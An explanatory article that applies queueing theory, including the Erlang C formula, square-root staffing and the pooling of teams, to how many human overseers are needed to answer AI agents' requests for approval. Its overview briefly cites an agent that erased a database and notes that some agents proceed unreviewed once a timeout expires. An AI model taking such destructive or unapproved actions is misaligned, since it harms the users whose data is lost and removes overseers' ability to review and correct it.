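# How many people it takes to answer AI agents' requests for help: queueing models for shared teams of human overseers

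## Help requests, human overseers and the staffing question

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little direction, such as a program that edits a company's code, a warehouse robot or a driverless car. Many agents can stop and ask a person for approval or advice. When one team answers requests from hundreds of agents, the requests sometimes arrive faster than the team can handle them, and a queue forms. How long the agents wait depends largely on how many people are on duty. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, relates the wait to the number of staff, how often requests arrive and how long each one takes to handle. Telephone call centers have long used it to decide how many people to put on a shift.

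Agner Krarup Erlang, a Danish engineer at the Copenhagen Telephone Exchange, published the first paper on queueing theory in 1909, treating incoming calls as random events. In 1917 he published formulas that link the volume of calls to the number of lines or operators. Erlang B covers exchanges that drop a call when every line is busy, and Erlang C covers systems where the call waits. In 1946 an international telephone committee named the unit of telephone traffic after him. Erlang's reasoning assumes that requests arrive more or less at random and that each one occupies one server completely for a while. The caller need not be human, so on the face of it the reasoning also applies to approval requests from software.

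### Why agents ask, and what a wait costs

Sometimes an agent stops because its designers require a person to approve certain actions, such as payments or deletions. It may also need a fact that only a person has, or meet a situation it doesn't know how to interpret, as a driverless car may at a junction where the traffic lights are out.

Anthropic studied how often and why its coding agent, Claude Code, stops. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* reports that in 35% of the stops the agent offered the user a choice between approaches, in 21% it sought diagnostic information, and in 13% it asked the user to clarify a vague request. On the hardest tasks it paused for clarification more than twice as often as on simple ones. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that the agent paused for clarification more often than people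 interrupted it. These questions went to the user who had set the task, not to a shared team, so the figures are weak evidence of how busy such a team would be. They suggest that much of the team's work would involve more than clicking "approve", and that harder tasks would bring more such work.

When an overseer is slow to answer, the mildest result is an idle agent and a user who has to wait. *When No One Answers the Escalation*, a tianpan.co blog post that draws on engineering experience and offers no measurements, describes a worse case. A stopped agent may be holding an open database transaction or an item of stock it reserved for an order it never finished, and other people and programs then have to work around it. Some designers avoid the stall by letting the agent go ahead when a timer runs out, but the agent then acts without anyone having reviewed the action.

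The same post points out that a software test can show that an agent asks for help at the right moments, but not that anyone will be there to answer.

### Why the question is live in 2026

People who work with agents already feel the shortage of attention. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents, most of them daily. They describe oversight as especially hard when developers must watch agents across several tasks and projects under time pressure, and they found that their interviewees settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and all were experienced users, so the findings reflect how advanced users work. Errors can be serious, and the researchers cite an agent that erased a database.

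One response is to ask people less often. Anthropic has made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code on several plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). In this mode, the user no longer gets a prompt for every step. Instead, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route, though it may still ask the user.

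Call centers went through something similar when they installed automated menus. *Telephone Call Centers*, a 2003 tutorial by Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, reports that at many banks the menu completed about 80% of calls without staff. It also points out that a menu both reduces the number of calls that reach staff and changes their average length, because it removes calls of a particular kind. Similarly, a classifier that settles the easy approvals should leave the harder ones for the team. If it halves the team's requests from 40 an hour to 20, but the average time per request rises from 6 minutes to 10, the hourly work drops only from 240 minutes to 200. Each additional agent also adds requests, so it is far from obvious that this kind of automation will shrink the team.

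The EU AI Act is also making human oversight a legal duty. Under Article 14, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, override or reverse an output, and stop the system in a safe state. Organizations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, under the Commission's *Article 26* text. Neither article sets a general number of overseers or a maximum wait. The Act does directly affect workload in remote biometric identification, because at least two competent people must separately confirm each match before the user of the system acts on it. There is an exception where the law considers this disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum.

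These duties do not apply yet. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the original date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems already on the market by these dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An organization that expects to fall under Article 14 thus has a year or more to work out how many people it needs to oversee its systems "effectively".

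### The call center's vocabulary

Below, "agent" always means an AI system, and "overseer" means the person who answers its requests for help. The call-center literature instead uses "agent" for the person who answers the phone. The table matches the other terms to their call-center equivalents and gives their values for the example that follows.

| Call-center term | Term here | Symbol | One team in the example |
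|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, caller | Agent | | |
| Agent, representative | Overseer | N (number on duty) | 5 |
| Call | Request | | |
| Arrival rate | Arrival rate | λ | 40 an hour |
| Average handle time | Mean handling time | 1/μ | 6 minutes |
| Offered load | Offered load | R = λ/μ | 4 erlangs |
| Occupancy | Utilization | ρ = R/N | 80% |
| Telephone service factor | Service level | | |

Handling time runs from when an overseer opens a request until they are free for the next one. It would include reading the agent's log beforehand and noting the decision afterwards, just as call centers include the "wrap-up" after the caller has hung up. The symbol μ stands for the number of requests one overseer completes in an hour of uninterrupted work. If each request takes 6 minutes, μ is 10.

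Offered load is the arrival rate multiplied by the mean handling time, with both in the same unit of time. It is a dimensionless number, expressed in erlangs, and equals the average number of overseers who would be busy if one were always free to take a new request. Halving the handling time therefore reduces the load as much as halving the number of requests. In the tianpan.co post's comparison, a reviewer settles a case in thirty seconds with good tooling and in ten minutes with poor tooling. At 40 requests an hour, the load with good tooling is a third of an erlang, which is part-time work for one person. With poor tooling it is 6.7 erlangs, which requires a team of at least seven.

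A pool is a group of overseers who draw from one common queue. In the simplest version, any of them can answer any request, and the oldest request goes first. Utilization is the share of their time on duty that they spend on requests, and it equals R/N if every request stays in the queue until someone answers it. Service level is the share of requests answered within a stated time, and Gans and colleagues give 20 or 30 seconds as the typical limit for telephone calls. Senior managers usually set the service level target, and planners look for the smallest N that meets it, because staff account for 60% to 70% of a call center's operating costs.

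N is the number of people at their posts, which is much smaller than the number on the payroll. Gans and colleagues describe a call center with 100 representatives taking calls at any moment and 200 on staff, because each spends only half the day on the phone. Filling five posts around the clock takes 840 hours of work a week, or 21 people working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness.

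### The running example

A team of five overseers might receive 40 requests an hour from 200 agents that each ask for help about once every five hours. If each request takes 6 minutes on average, the team has 240 minutes of work per hour, or 4 erlangs, and its utilization is 80%.

Ten such teams together receive 400 requests an hour, carry 40 erlangs and employ 50 overseers, so utilization is still 80%. If each team keeps its own queue, requests can wait at one team while overseers on another are idle. A single queue for all 50 overseers avoids this. Gans and colleagues report that in large, well-run call centers, staff can be busy 90% to 95% of the time while about half of callers get an answer immediately. They call such centers the exception, but a team of five could not come close to achieving both.

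The example also needs an assumption about when requests arrive. The standard one is a Poisson process, in which a new request is equally likely in every short stretch of time, and unlikely in any one of them, regardless of when earlier requests came. This describes requests well when they come from many agents that each rarely ask for help and do so independently of the others, just as it describes telephone calls from a city's many subscribers.

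Requests that are random in this sense arrive unevenly. At 40 requests an hour, an average of four arrive every six minutes, but about one six-minute stretch in fifty has none and about one in twenty has eight or more.

The Poisson process also requires a constant rate of requests, and call-center planners usually treat the rate as constant within each half-hour or hour. When the requests come from software, the independence assumption is more likely to fail than the constant-rate assumption. A faulty model update or a change in the data that many agents read can make them all stop at once, as the tianpan.co post warns, and the Poisson process then understates the peaks.

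Handling times also vary. The usual model is an exponential distribution, with many short times and a few very long ones. With a mean of 6 minutes, one request in twenty takes longer than 18 minutes.

### Why four overseers are not enough

If requests bring in four erlangs of work, meaning an average of four hours of work every hour, four overseers aren't enough. Requests arrive unevenly, so overseers are sometimes idle, and a team of four has no spare capacity to make up that time later. If every request waits until it is answered, the average backlog keeps growing unless there is a fifth overseer.

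Service capacity "cannot be inventoried", as Gans and colleagues put it. If a slow half-hour leaves two overseers idle, their unused time can't be saved for the rush that follows, but work left over from a rush does carry forward. In the example, the work that arrives in an hour averages four hours, with a standard deviation of about 54 minutes. An hour that runs 54 minutes over leaves that much work in the queue, while an hour that runs 54 minutes under reduces the queue only if there is one.

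With exactly four overseers, the backlog has no tendency to shrink. It rises and falls at random but cannot go below zero, so its average keeps growing, roughly with the square root of elapsed time. Under the assumptions above, a team of four that starts with an empty queue will have an average of about 18 requests waiting after eight hours, and a new request will then wait nearly half an hour. If the team works without a break for four times as long, the average backlog roughly doubles. The Erlang C model requires N to be strictly greater than R because the average backlog otherwise never settles.

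Real queues do not grow forever, because people stay late or hurry, agents time out, and many queues empty overnight when the work stops. But these all compensate for a shortage of staff, and the team was there to prevent hurried oversight and timed-out requests.

With a fifth overseer, the team can complete 50 requests an hour while 40 arrive, so it works off a backlog of 18 in a little under two hours on average. The queue's length has a stable long-run average, but some requests still have to wait because all five overseers are sometimes busy when a request arrives.

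## Theory: waiting in one pool and what happens near full utilization

The Erlang C formula gives the share of requests that have to wait, and a short calculation then gives the length of the wait. The formula applies to the M/M/N queueing model. The first M stands for memoryless arrivals (a Poisson process), the second for memoryless handling times (an exponential distribution), and N is the number of overseers.

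The Technion lecture slides *Stochastic Markovian Service Station in Steady State* call this model the workhorse of call-center planning and list its assumptions. Requests arrive at random at a constant average rate λ. The overseers work independently and at the same speed, take the oldest request first, and never sit idle while a request is waiting. Every request stays until an overseer has dealt with it. Real requests may not behave like this, but the assumptions make the mathematics short enough to do by hand.

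Most of the model's simplicity comes from the exponential distribution. If an overseer has already spent ten minutes on a request, the expected time remaining is still six minutes, the same as for a new request. Herzog shows in *Proof of the Erlang C formula* that no other continuous distribution has this property. Because of it, predicting what comes next requires only the number of requests in the system (those in hand plus those waiting). With any other distribution, one would also need to know how long each overseer had spent on the current request.

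### Deriving Erlang C

Let i be the number of requests in the system. Each arrival raises i by one, and the arrival rate is λ whatever i is. Each completion lowers i by one. When i is at most N, every request has its own overseer, so the completion rate is iμ. When i is greater than N, the extra requests wait and the completion rate stays at Nμ.

Over a long period, i must rise from 3 to 4 about as often as it falls from 4 to 3, since it can't make the same climb twice without coming down in between. The same holds for every other pair of neighbors. Writing p(i) for the share of time with i requests in the system, this balance of flows gives

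λ · p(i) = (i + 1)μ · p(i + 1) for i below N

λ · p(i) = Nμ · p(i + 1) for i = N and above

Dividing through, each p(i + 1) equals p(i) times R/(i + 1) below N, and p(i) times ρ from N on.

For the team of five, if the empty system has a weight of 1, the weights for one to five requests are 4, 8, 10.67, 10.67 and 8.53. After that, each weight is 80% of the one before, so the weights from five requests upward add up to 8.53/(1 − 0.8) = 42.67. The total of all the weights is 77. All five overseers are therefore busy 42.67/77 = 55.4% of the time, and the whole team is idle 1/77 = 1.3% of the time. With Poisson arrivals, requests come at the same average rate however busy the team is, so 55.4% is also the share of requests that find everyone busy and have to wait.

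In general the probability of waiting, C, is

C = T/(S + T)

where S = 1 + R + R²/2! + … + R^(N−1)/(N−1)! is the total weight of the states with an overseer free, and T = (R^N/N!) × 1/(1 − ρ) is the total weight of the states with none free.

For a pool of several hundred, the powers and factorials overflow a calculator. Planners get around this with Erlang B, the formula for systems that have no queue and turn a request away when everyone is busy. If B(n) is the share that n overseers would turn away, then

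B(0) = 1

B(n) = R · B(n − 1)/(n + R · B(n − 1))

C = B(N)/(1 − ρ + ρ · B(N))

With R = 4, the recursion gives 0.8, 0.615, 0.451, 0.311 and 0.199. The last step gives C = 0.199/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.199) = 0.554, as before. C is always larger than B because queued requests take up an overseer's time later, while requests that are turned away don't.

### How long the wait lasts

While all five overseers are busy, they complete 50 requests an hour between them, or one every 72 seconds. A request that has to wait needs an average of 1/(1 − ρ) = 5 completions before its turn comes, so it waits 6 minutes on average. In symbols this is 1/(Nμ − λ), one divided by the difference between what the team can complete and what arrives. Counting the requests that don't wait at all, the mean is

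mean wait = C/(Nμ − λ)

which for the team of five is 0.554/10 of an hour, or 3.3 minutes.

That average describes hardly any actual request, since 45% wait for no time and some wait far longer than 3.3 minutes. The whole distribution is just as easy to get. As Herzog's proof shows, the wait of a request that does have to queue is itself exponential, so

P(W > t) = C · e^(−(Nμ − λ)t)

The probability of waiting more than five minutes is 0.554 × e^(−10 × 5/60) = 0.24, so at 40 requests an hour, nearly ten an hour wait that long. About 4.5% wait more than 15 minutes.

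This team would answer 76% of requests within five minutes, just short of the 80% a manager might want. A sixth overseer would cut the mean wait to 51 seconds and raise the share answered within five minutes to about 95%.

### Loading a pool of 50

Suppose the operator of the 50-overseer pool from the running example keeps adding agents without adding overseers.

| Offered load | Utilization | Spare capacity (requests an hour) | Requests that wait | Mean wait | Wait over 1 minute | Mean time to clear 100 waiting requests |
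|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 erlangs | 80% | 100 | 9% | 3 s | 2% | 1 hour |
| 45 erlangs | 90% | 50 | 36% | 26 s | 16% | 2 hours |
| 48 erlangs | 96% | 20 | 69% | 125 s | 50% | 5 hours |
| 49 erlangs | 98% | 10 | 84% | 302 s | 71% | 10 hours |

From the first row to the third, the work rises by a fifth and the mean wait rises by a factor of 40. Spare capacity, Nμ − λ, is the denominator in the formula for the mean wait. It drops from 100 requests an hour to 20, so a request that has to queue waits five times as long, and a request is also eight times as likely to have to queue. Going from 48 erlangs to 49 more than doubles the mean wait, though it adds only 2% more work, which is well within the error of most forecasts.

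So utilization alone is a poor guide to waiting. The team of five at 80% and the pool of 50 at 98% both have spare capacity for 10 more requests an hour, and in both, a request that queues waits 6 minutes on average.

Technion's *QED Q's* (2006), slides for a talk at Stanford, has a more extreme case, with 100 people and calls of 3 minutes 45 seconds. At 1,585 calls an hour, the staff are busy 99.1% of the time and the mean wait is 3 minutes 34 seconds. Fourteen more calls an hour raise the mean wait to 59 minutes 33 seconds, because the staff can complete 1,600 calls an hour, which leaves capacity for only one more. Hiring one more person cuts the wait to 3 minutes 6 seconds, and hiring five cuts it to 23 seconds.

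These figures are long-run averages under a steady load, and no operator could hold a real pool at 99.9% utilization. In planning, underestimating the load is riskier than overestimating it. A pool planned for 45 erlangs that gets 42 wastes a little money, but if a pool planned for 48 gets 51, its queue keeps growing for as long as the load stays that high.

### Slow recovery

Spare capacity also determines how fast a pool clears a backlog. Suppose an outage leaves 100 requests waiting. At 40 erlangs, the pool of 50 clears them in an hour on average. At 48 erlangs it needs five hours, because new requests take up almost all of the overseers' time. Requests that arrive during those hours join the back of the line and wait too.

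Gamarnik and Goldberg (2010), in *On the rate of convergence to stationarity of the M/M/N queue*, study how quickly a pool forgets a disturbance of this kind. They build on a result by the mathematician Erik van Doorn: above a certain utilization, the difference between the pool's current condition and its long-run pattern eventually shrinks exponentially, at the rate

(√(Nμ) − √λ)²

The formula applies to every row of the table. At 40 erlangs, the difference falls to about 37% of its size every 11 minutes. The same drop takes 46 minutes at 45 erlangs, almost five hours at 48, and about 20 hours at 49. Halving the spare capacity roughly quadruples the time this drop takes.

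The 302-second average wait in the last row of the table applies to a pool that has run at 49 erlangs for days. A pool that opens each morning with an empty queue and closes after eight hours would average less, and one that starts with a backlog from the day before could average much more. Very close to full utilization, Erlang C is therefore useful as a warning of long waits, but it predicts the wait on any particular day poorly.

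The derivation fails when utilization reaches 100%. Above N requests, each weight is ρ times the one before it. If ρ is below 1, the weights shrink and have a finite total, so dividing each weight by the total gives a share of time. If ρ is 1 or more, the total is infinite and no set of shares satisfies the balance equations. At exactly 100%, the backlog drifts upward with the square root of time, as it did for the team of four. Above 100%, it grows in proportion to time. At 51 erlangs, for example, the pool of 50 receives 510 requests an hour and can complete 500, so in the long run the queue grows by 10 requests an hour.

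### When handling times vary more

Exponential handling times vary a lot, since their standard deviation equals their mean. Handling times for agents' requests could easily vary more. Suppose that 90% of requests are quick approvals that take 2 minutes and 10% are investigations that take 42 minutes. The mean is still 6 minutes, so offered load and utilization don't change, but the standard deviation is now 12 minutes. Queueing theorists measure this variation with the squared coefficient of variation, c², which is the variance divided by the square of the mean. It is 0 if every request takes the same time, 1 for the exponential distribution and 4 for this mixture.

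For a single overseer and Poisson arrivals there is an exact answer. A new request has to wait for two things. If the overseer is busy, which has probability ρ, it waits for the rest of the request in hand, and this remainder averages (1 + c²)/2 times the mean handling time. It also waits for all the requests ahead of it in the queue. If W is the mean wait, there are λW of those on average, and they take λW/μ = ρW to handle. Therefore

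W = ρ × (1 + c²)/2 × 1/μ + ρW

and solving for W gives

W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × 1/μ

This is the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which *Non-Markovian Queues and Approximations* gives in an equivalent form for the number of requests waiting. An overseer who works alone at 80% utilization receives 8 requests an hour. The mean wait is 12 minutes if each request takes exactly 6 minutes, 24 minutes if the times are exponential with the same mean, and an hour with the mixture. Most of the requests facing that hour-long wait are approvals that take 2 minutes to handle.

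The hour comes from how long investigations take. They are a tenth of the requests but take up 70% of the overseer's working time, so a request that arrives while the overseer is busy has most likely arrived during an investigation. Whatever request the overseer is working on has an average of 15 minutes left, although the average request takes only 6 minutes in total.

No comparably simple exact formula exists for several overseers. Planners use the Allen–Cunneen approximation, which takes the Erlang C wait and scales it:

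mean wait ≈ (c_a² + c_s²)/2 × Erlang C wait

Here c_s² is the squared coefficient of variation of handling times, and c_a² is the squared coefficient of variation of the gaps between requests. For Poisson arrivals, c_a² is 1. The formula assumes that the gaps are independent, so it doesn't cover a fault that makes hundreds of agents ask at once.

The mixture multiplies the mean wait by a factor of (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. For the team of five, the mean wait rises from 3.3 minutes to 8.3. For the pool of 50, it rises from 26 seconds to 65 at 45 erlangs, and from about 2 minutes to more than 5 at 48. If every request took exactly 6 minutes, the factor would be one half and the team of five would have a mean wait of 1.7 minutes. With the mixture, adding a sixth overseer to that team would still cut the mean wait from 8.3 minutes to about 2.1.

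The factor has good mathematical support near full load. John Kingman conjectured in 1965 that it becomes exact as utilization approaches 100% with the number of servers held fixed, and later work proved him right, as Li and Goldberg (2017) recount in *Simple and explicit bounds for multi-server queues*. Kingman had shown in 1962 that the mean queue for one server is at most 1/(1 − ρ) times a constant that depends on the variability. Li and Goldberg proved the first bound of this kind for any number of servers, a problem that had been open for over fifty years. Variable handling times can therefore make the queue several times longer at every load, but as long as extremely long ones are rare enough, they don't make it grow faster than 1/(1 − ρ) near full utilization.

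At ordinary loads the approximation is less reliable. *A note on the accuracy of several existing approximations for M/Ph/m queues*, by Begin and Brandwajn, compares six formulas with exact numerical solutions for systems of 2 to 12 servers. One of the six, listed as Lee's approximation, is the Allen–Cunneen formula with Poisson arrivals. All six did well when the coefficient of variation (c, not its square) was below about 4 and the skewness, a measure of how far the longest times stretch out, was below about 30. The mixture above has values of 2 and 2.7, so the estimate of 8.3 minutes should be close to the exact value.

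When both measures were high, none of the formulas was acceptable, and Lee's overestimated the queue, sometimes by more than 50%. A likely reason is that one enormous request ties up only one overseer while the others keep answering requests. Both measures exceed those limits even if only one request in a thousand takes two working days and the rest take 6 minutes. Li and Goldberg mention a related result: two queues can have the same mean and variance of arrivals and handling times but very different mean waits. A team with such rare, huge cases would do better to simulate its queue with recorded handling times than to use a formula based only on the mean and variance. If it does use the formula, it will probably hire too many overseers.

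## Theory: what merging teams saves, and the square-root staffing rule

Ten teams of five, each with 4 erlangs of work and its own queue, have on average a total of ten idle overseers and 22 waiting requests. Any one team has a free overseer about 45% of the time and a queue about 44%. If the teams are independent, more than 99% of the time at least one team has a free overseer while another has a request waiting.

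When all 50 overseers share a single queue, the average number of waiting requests drops from 22 to about 0.3. Ten overseers are still idle on average, because the amount of work hasn't changed.

Merging also evens out the work. Suppose there were unlimited overseers, so that someone started on each request the moment it arrived. With Poisson arrivals, the number of requests in hand would then follow a Poisson distribution, whose mean is R and whose standard deviation is √R. For one team, that means 4 requests on average with a standard deviation of 2, which is half the average. For all ten together it means 40 with a standard deviation of 6.3, or 16% of the average, because a rush at one team usually falls in an ordinary or slow period at the others. When n equal teams merge, the load grows n-fold but its spread grows only √n-fold. (If something makes the agents of all ten teams ask at once,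 the rushes coincide and nothing cancels.)

### Shorter waits or fewer overseers

An operator can use this gain to shorten the waits, to cut staff, or to do some of each. Erlang C gives these results for the ten teams, which together carry 40 erlangs:

| Arrangement | Overseers | Utilization | Requests that wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate teams | 50 | 80% | 55% | 3.3 min |
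| One pool, same staff | 50 | 80% | 9% | 3 s |
| One pool, about the same share waiting | 43 | 93% | 54% | 65 s |
| One pool, mean wait no longer than before | 42 | 95% | 67% | 2 min |

With 43 overseers in one pool, a request is about as likely to wait as it was with ten separate teams, but a request that has to queue waits 2 minutes on average instead of 6. This is because the pool can handle 30 more requests an hour than it receives, while each separate team could handle only 10 more. If the posts are staffed around the clock, having seven fewer posts means about 29 fewer people on 40-hour weeks.

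The smaller pool has less spare capacity, though. Each of the separate teams could take 25% more requests before its queue began to grow without limit. The pool of 43 could take only 7.5% more, and the pool of 42 only 5%. An operator who doesn't know the load to within a few percent should keep some of the seven people saved by merging.

The first mergers, when teams are still small, shorten waits the most. At 80% utilization, joining two teams of five cuts the mean wait from 3.3 minutes to 74 seconds. Joining two teams of 50 can save at most 3 seconds, because the mean wait is already that short.

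### Deriving the square-root rule

The Poisson calculation suggests how many overseers a pool of any size needs. For a large load, the number of requests in hand is close to a normal distribution with mean R and standard deviation √R. To cover demand most of the time, a planner can therefore staff for the average plus some number β of standard deviations:

N = R + β√R

Under the normal approximation, the number of requests in hand exceeds N with probability 1 − Φ(β), where Φ(β) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below β. The pool of 50 has a margin of 10 overseers over its 40 erlangs, so β is 10/6.3 = 1.58 and the probability is 5.7%.

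Erlang C gives 8.7% for the share of requests that wait, so the normal approximation is too optimistic. The approximation assumes unlimited overseers, so it leaves out the backlog after a rush. The error grows as the margin shrinks. At β = 0.5, the approximation gives 31%, but slightly more than half of requests actually wait.

The form of the rule is still right, and only the link between β and waiting needs correcting. Halfin and Whitt (1981), in *Heavy-Traffic Limits for Queues with Many Exponential Servers*, supplied the correction. In a large pool, the share of requests that wait is approximately

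P(β) = 1/(1 + β · Φ(β)/φ(β))

where φ(β) = e^(−β²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the normal curve at β. For β = 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, the function gives 50%, 22%, 8.5% and 2.7%.

A derivation in the Technion slides shows where the function comes from. A pool alternates between spells in which everyone is busy and spells in which at least one overseer is free. In the pool of 43, the first kind lasts 2 minutes on average and the second 1.7 minutes, so everyone is busy 2/3.7 = 54% of the time. In general, the mean length of a spell with everyone busy is

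1/μ × 1/(β√R)

and in a large pool the mean length of a spell with someone free is close to

1/μ × Φ(β)/(φ(β)√R)

Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives P(β), the share of requests that wait. The √R cancels, so quadrupling the load at the same β halves the length of both kinds of spell without changing that share.

Halfin and Whitt's theorem makes this exact as the pool grows without bound. Three conditions are then equivalent: the share of requests that wait approaches a value strictly between 0 and 1, the idle share of the overseers' time shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and staffing follows R + β√R. Earlier limit theorems had covered two more extreme cases: a fixed number of servers with utilization approaching 100%, where eventually nearly every request waits, and a growing pool with utilization fixed below 100%, where almost none do.

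The formula describes the limit of an infinitely large pool, so for real pools it needs checking against exact Erlang C. In each row below, β is 0.5 and the mean handling time is 6 minutes.

| Offered load | Overseers | Utilization | Requests that wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 erlangs | 5 | 80% | 55.4% | 199 s |
| 16 erlangs | 18 | 89% | 53.1% | 96 s |
| 100 erlangs | 105 | 95% | 51.6% | 37 s |
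| 400 erlangs | 410 | 98% | 51.0% | 18 s |

The limit is 50.5%, so the formula is only five percentage points off even for a team of five. The relative error grows with the margin. For the pool of 50, the formula gives 7.1% instead of 8.7%, but a planner who used it to aim for 8.7% would get 49.4 overseers, less than one short of the 50 needed. *Refining Square-Root Safety Staffing by Expanding Erlang C* gives theoretical support for what planners had already noticed in practice, that the rule is accurate for moderate-sized systems, and offers an equally simple refinement.

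The table also shows that the savings shrink as a share of staff as pools grow. Utilization rises by 9 points when the load goes from 4 erlangs to 16, but by just over 2 when it goes from 100 to 400. Two pools that merge at the same β save about 30% of their combined margin, but in a large pool the margin is only a small part of the staff.

The rule allows for random fluctuation around a known average. *Capacity sizing under parameter uncertainty* shows that the square-root logic no longer holds when the average itself is uncertain enough.

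### Three policies for growth

A pool with 25 erlangs of work and 30 overseers has a margin of five people, which is 20% of the load and also one times the square root of the load. As the load grows, holding the margin at five people, at 20% of the load or at one times its square root leads to different numbers of staff.

A quality-driven policy sets the margin at a fixed percentage of the load, typically 10% to 20%. As the pool grows, waiting nearly disappears and utilization stays the same. An efficiency-driven policy adds a small fixed number of people, such as two or three, whatever the load. As the pool grows, utilization approaches 100%, nearly every request waits, and the mean wait with a margin of two is about half the mean handling time. The square-root rule falls between these policies. Under it, utilization rises with size while the share of requests that wait stays about the same.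 Queueing theorists call this the quality- and efficiency-driven regime, or QED. *Economies-of-scale in many-server queueing systems* (van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart, 2017) reviews its mathematics for systems that range from tens of checkouts to thousands of processors.

The Technion slides work through the merger of four call centers that each have 25 erlangs of work, 30 staff and 5-minute calls. Before the merger, 22% of each center's callers wait, and the mean wait is 15 seconds. The merged center needs 120 staff to keep utilization at 83%, and the mean wait falls to half a second. It needs 110 to keep the share of callers who wait at 22%, with a mean wait of 7 seconds, and about 107 to keep the mean wait near 15 seconds. If nine such centers merge, the same three targets take 270, 240 and about 233 staff, so the choice of target matters more as the operation grows.

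### Choosing β from costs

Borst, Mandelbaum and Reiman (2004), in *Dimensioning Large Call Centers*, choose β by weighing the cost of staff against the cost of waiting. Let c be the cost of one overseer for an hour and d the cost of keeping one agent waiting for an hour. The margin costs cβ√R an hour. The average number of requests waiting is √R · P(β)/β, so the waiting costs d times that. Together they come to

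√R × (cβ + d · P(β)/β)

Since √R multiplies everything, the best β doesn't depend on the size of the pool. It depends only on the ratio r = d/c, and for r up to about 10 it is close to

β = √(r/(1 + 0.253r))

If an hour of waiting costs as much as an hour of an overseer's time, β is 0.89, which gives 45.6 overseers for the 40-erlang pool. The exact Erlang C calculation gives 45 as the cheapest number, and 46 costs almost the same. If waiting costs five times as much, β is 1.49 and both methods give 49. Borst and his co-authors tested their approximations over a wide range of sizes and costs and found that they gave the optimal number or missed it by one person.

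An operator who has never put a price on waiting can infer one from its staffing level. Keeping 50 overseers for the 40 erlangs is cheapest if an hour of waiting costs between about 6 and 8.5 times as much as an hour of an overseer's time. Cutting to 43 is cheapest if an hour of waiting costs between a sixth and a third as much as an overseer's hour. The lower price may well be right for a software agent working overnight on something nobody needs until morning, but it would be hard to defend for a driverless car blocking a junction.

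A service-level target also implies a value for callers' time. The Technion slides give the example of a call center with 400 erlangs of work and 4-minute calls. With 411 staff, it can answer 80% of calls within 20 seconds, which implies that a caller's hour is worth about a third of an employee's. Service is reasonable even at that low value because the center is so large. With 429 staff, only one caller in a hundred waits more than 20 seconds, and the implied value of a caller's hour rises to five times that of an employee's. At a smaller center with 120 erlangs, answering 99% of calls immediately takes 146 staff and implies that callers' time is worth 75 times that of the staff. The slides suggest that this makes sense only where staff cost very little or delays do serious harm, as in emergencies.

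### When merging always helps

Telephone engineers long assumed that merging teams shortens waits. *Resource Sharing For Efficiency in Traffic Systems* (Smith and Whitt, 1981) proved it for Erlang C queues with equal mean handling times. The mean wait in the merged pool is no longer than the average over all requests to the separate teams, whatever the teams' sizes and however the load is split between them. Requests arrive at the same rate either way, but with the same total number in the system, separate teams sometimes complete them more slowly because an overseer on one team may be idle while requests wait for the other.

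The theorem is about the average, and merging can slightly increase the mean wait for a lightly loaded team. If a team of five with 2 erlangs of work merges with a team of five that has 4, the mean wait for both becomes 9 seconds, up from 7 for the first team and down from 199 for the second.

Smith and Whitt extended the result to other patterns of arrivals and handling times, provided that handling times follow the same distribution in both teams and arrivals don't depend on the state of the queue. AI agents break the second condition slightly, because an agent waiting for an answer doesn't send new requests. In the running example, only about 3% of the 200 agents are waiting or being helped at any moment, so this should matter little. It would matter more with a few agents that each ask very often. The proof also assumes that people work as fast from a shared queue as from their own.

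### When requests take very different times

The first condition is a more serious restriction. *To Pool or Not to Pool in Call Centers* (van Dijk and van der Sluis, 2008) gives an example with two servers. One handles 50 one-minute calls an hour, and the other handles 5 ten-minute calls an hour, so both are busy 83% of the time. With separate queues, the mean wait is 2.5 minutes for short calls, 25 minutes for long ones and 4.55 minutes overall. With one shared queue, it is 6.15 minutes for everyone. Merging makes the average wait about a third longer, and the short calls, which are 91% of the total, wait more than twice as long.

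Two opposing effects are at work. Merging reduces idle time, but it also puts short calls behind long ones. If the long calls take k times as long and are k times as rare, so that both kinds bring equal work, the ratio of the merged wait to the separate wait is approximately

ρ/(1 + ρ) × (k + 1)²/(4k)

The first factor, the gain from sharing two servers, is always below one half. The second comes from the variability that mixing creates, through the same (1 + c²)/2 term that lengthened the queue in the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula. With k = 10 it is about 3, which outweighs the gain. For two servers and fixed handling times, van Dijk and van der Sluis conclude that merging is sure to shorten the average wait only when k is at most 5, and to shorten the waits of both kinds of call only when k is at most 3.

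Larger groups gain more from sharing, so its drawback shrinks as groups grow. Van Dijk and van der Sluis simulated pairs of equal groups at 90% utilization, again with calls of 1 and 10 minutes. The table gives the mean wait in minutes, and its last column gives the wait under the best rule they found for partial sharing.

| Servers in each group | Separate queues | One queue | Partial sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
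| 1 | 8.18 | 11.53 | 4.37 |
| 5 | 1.41 | 1.76 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

With 20 servers in each group, merging doesn't change the average wait. With 50, it shortens the average wait, though short calls still wait slightly longer than they would in their own queue. At that size, all the waits are only a few seconds.

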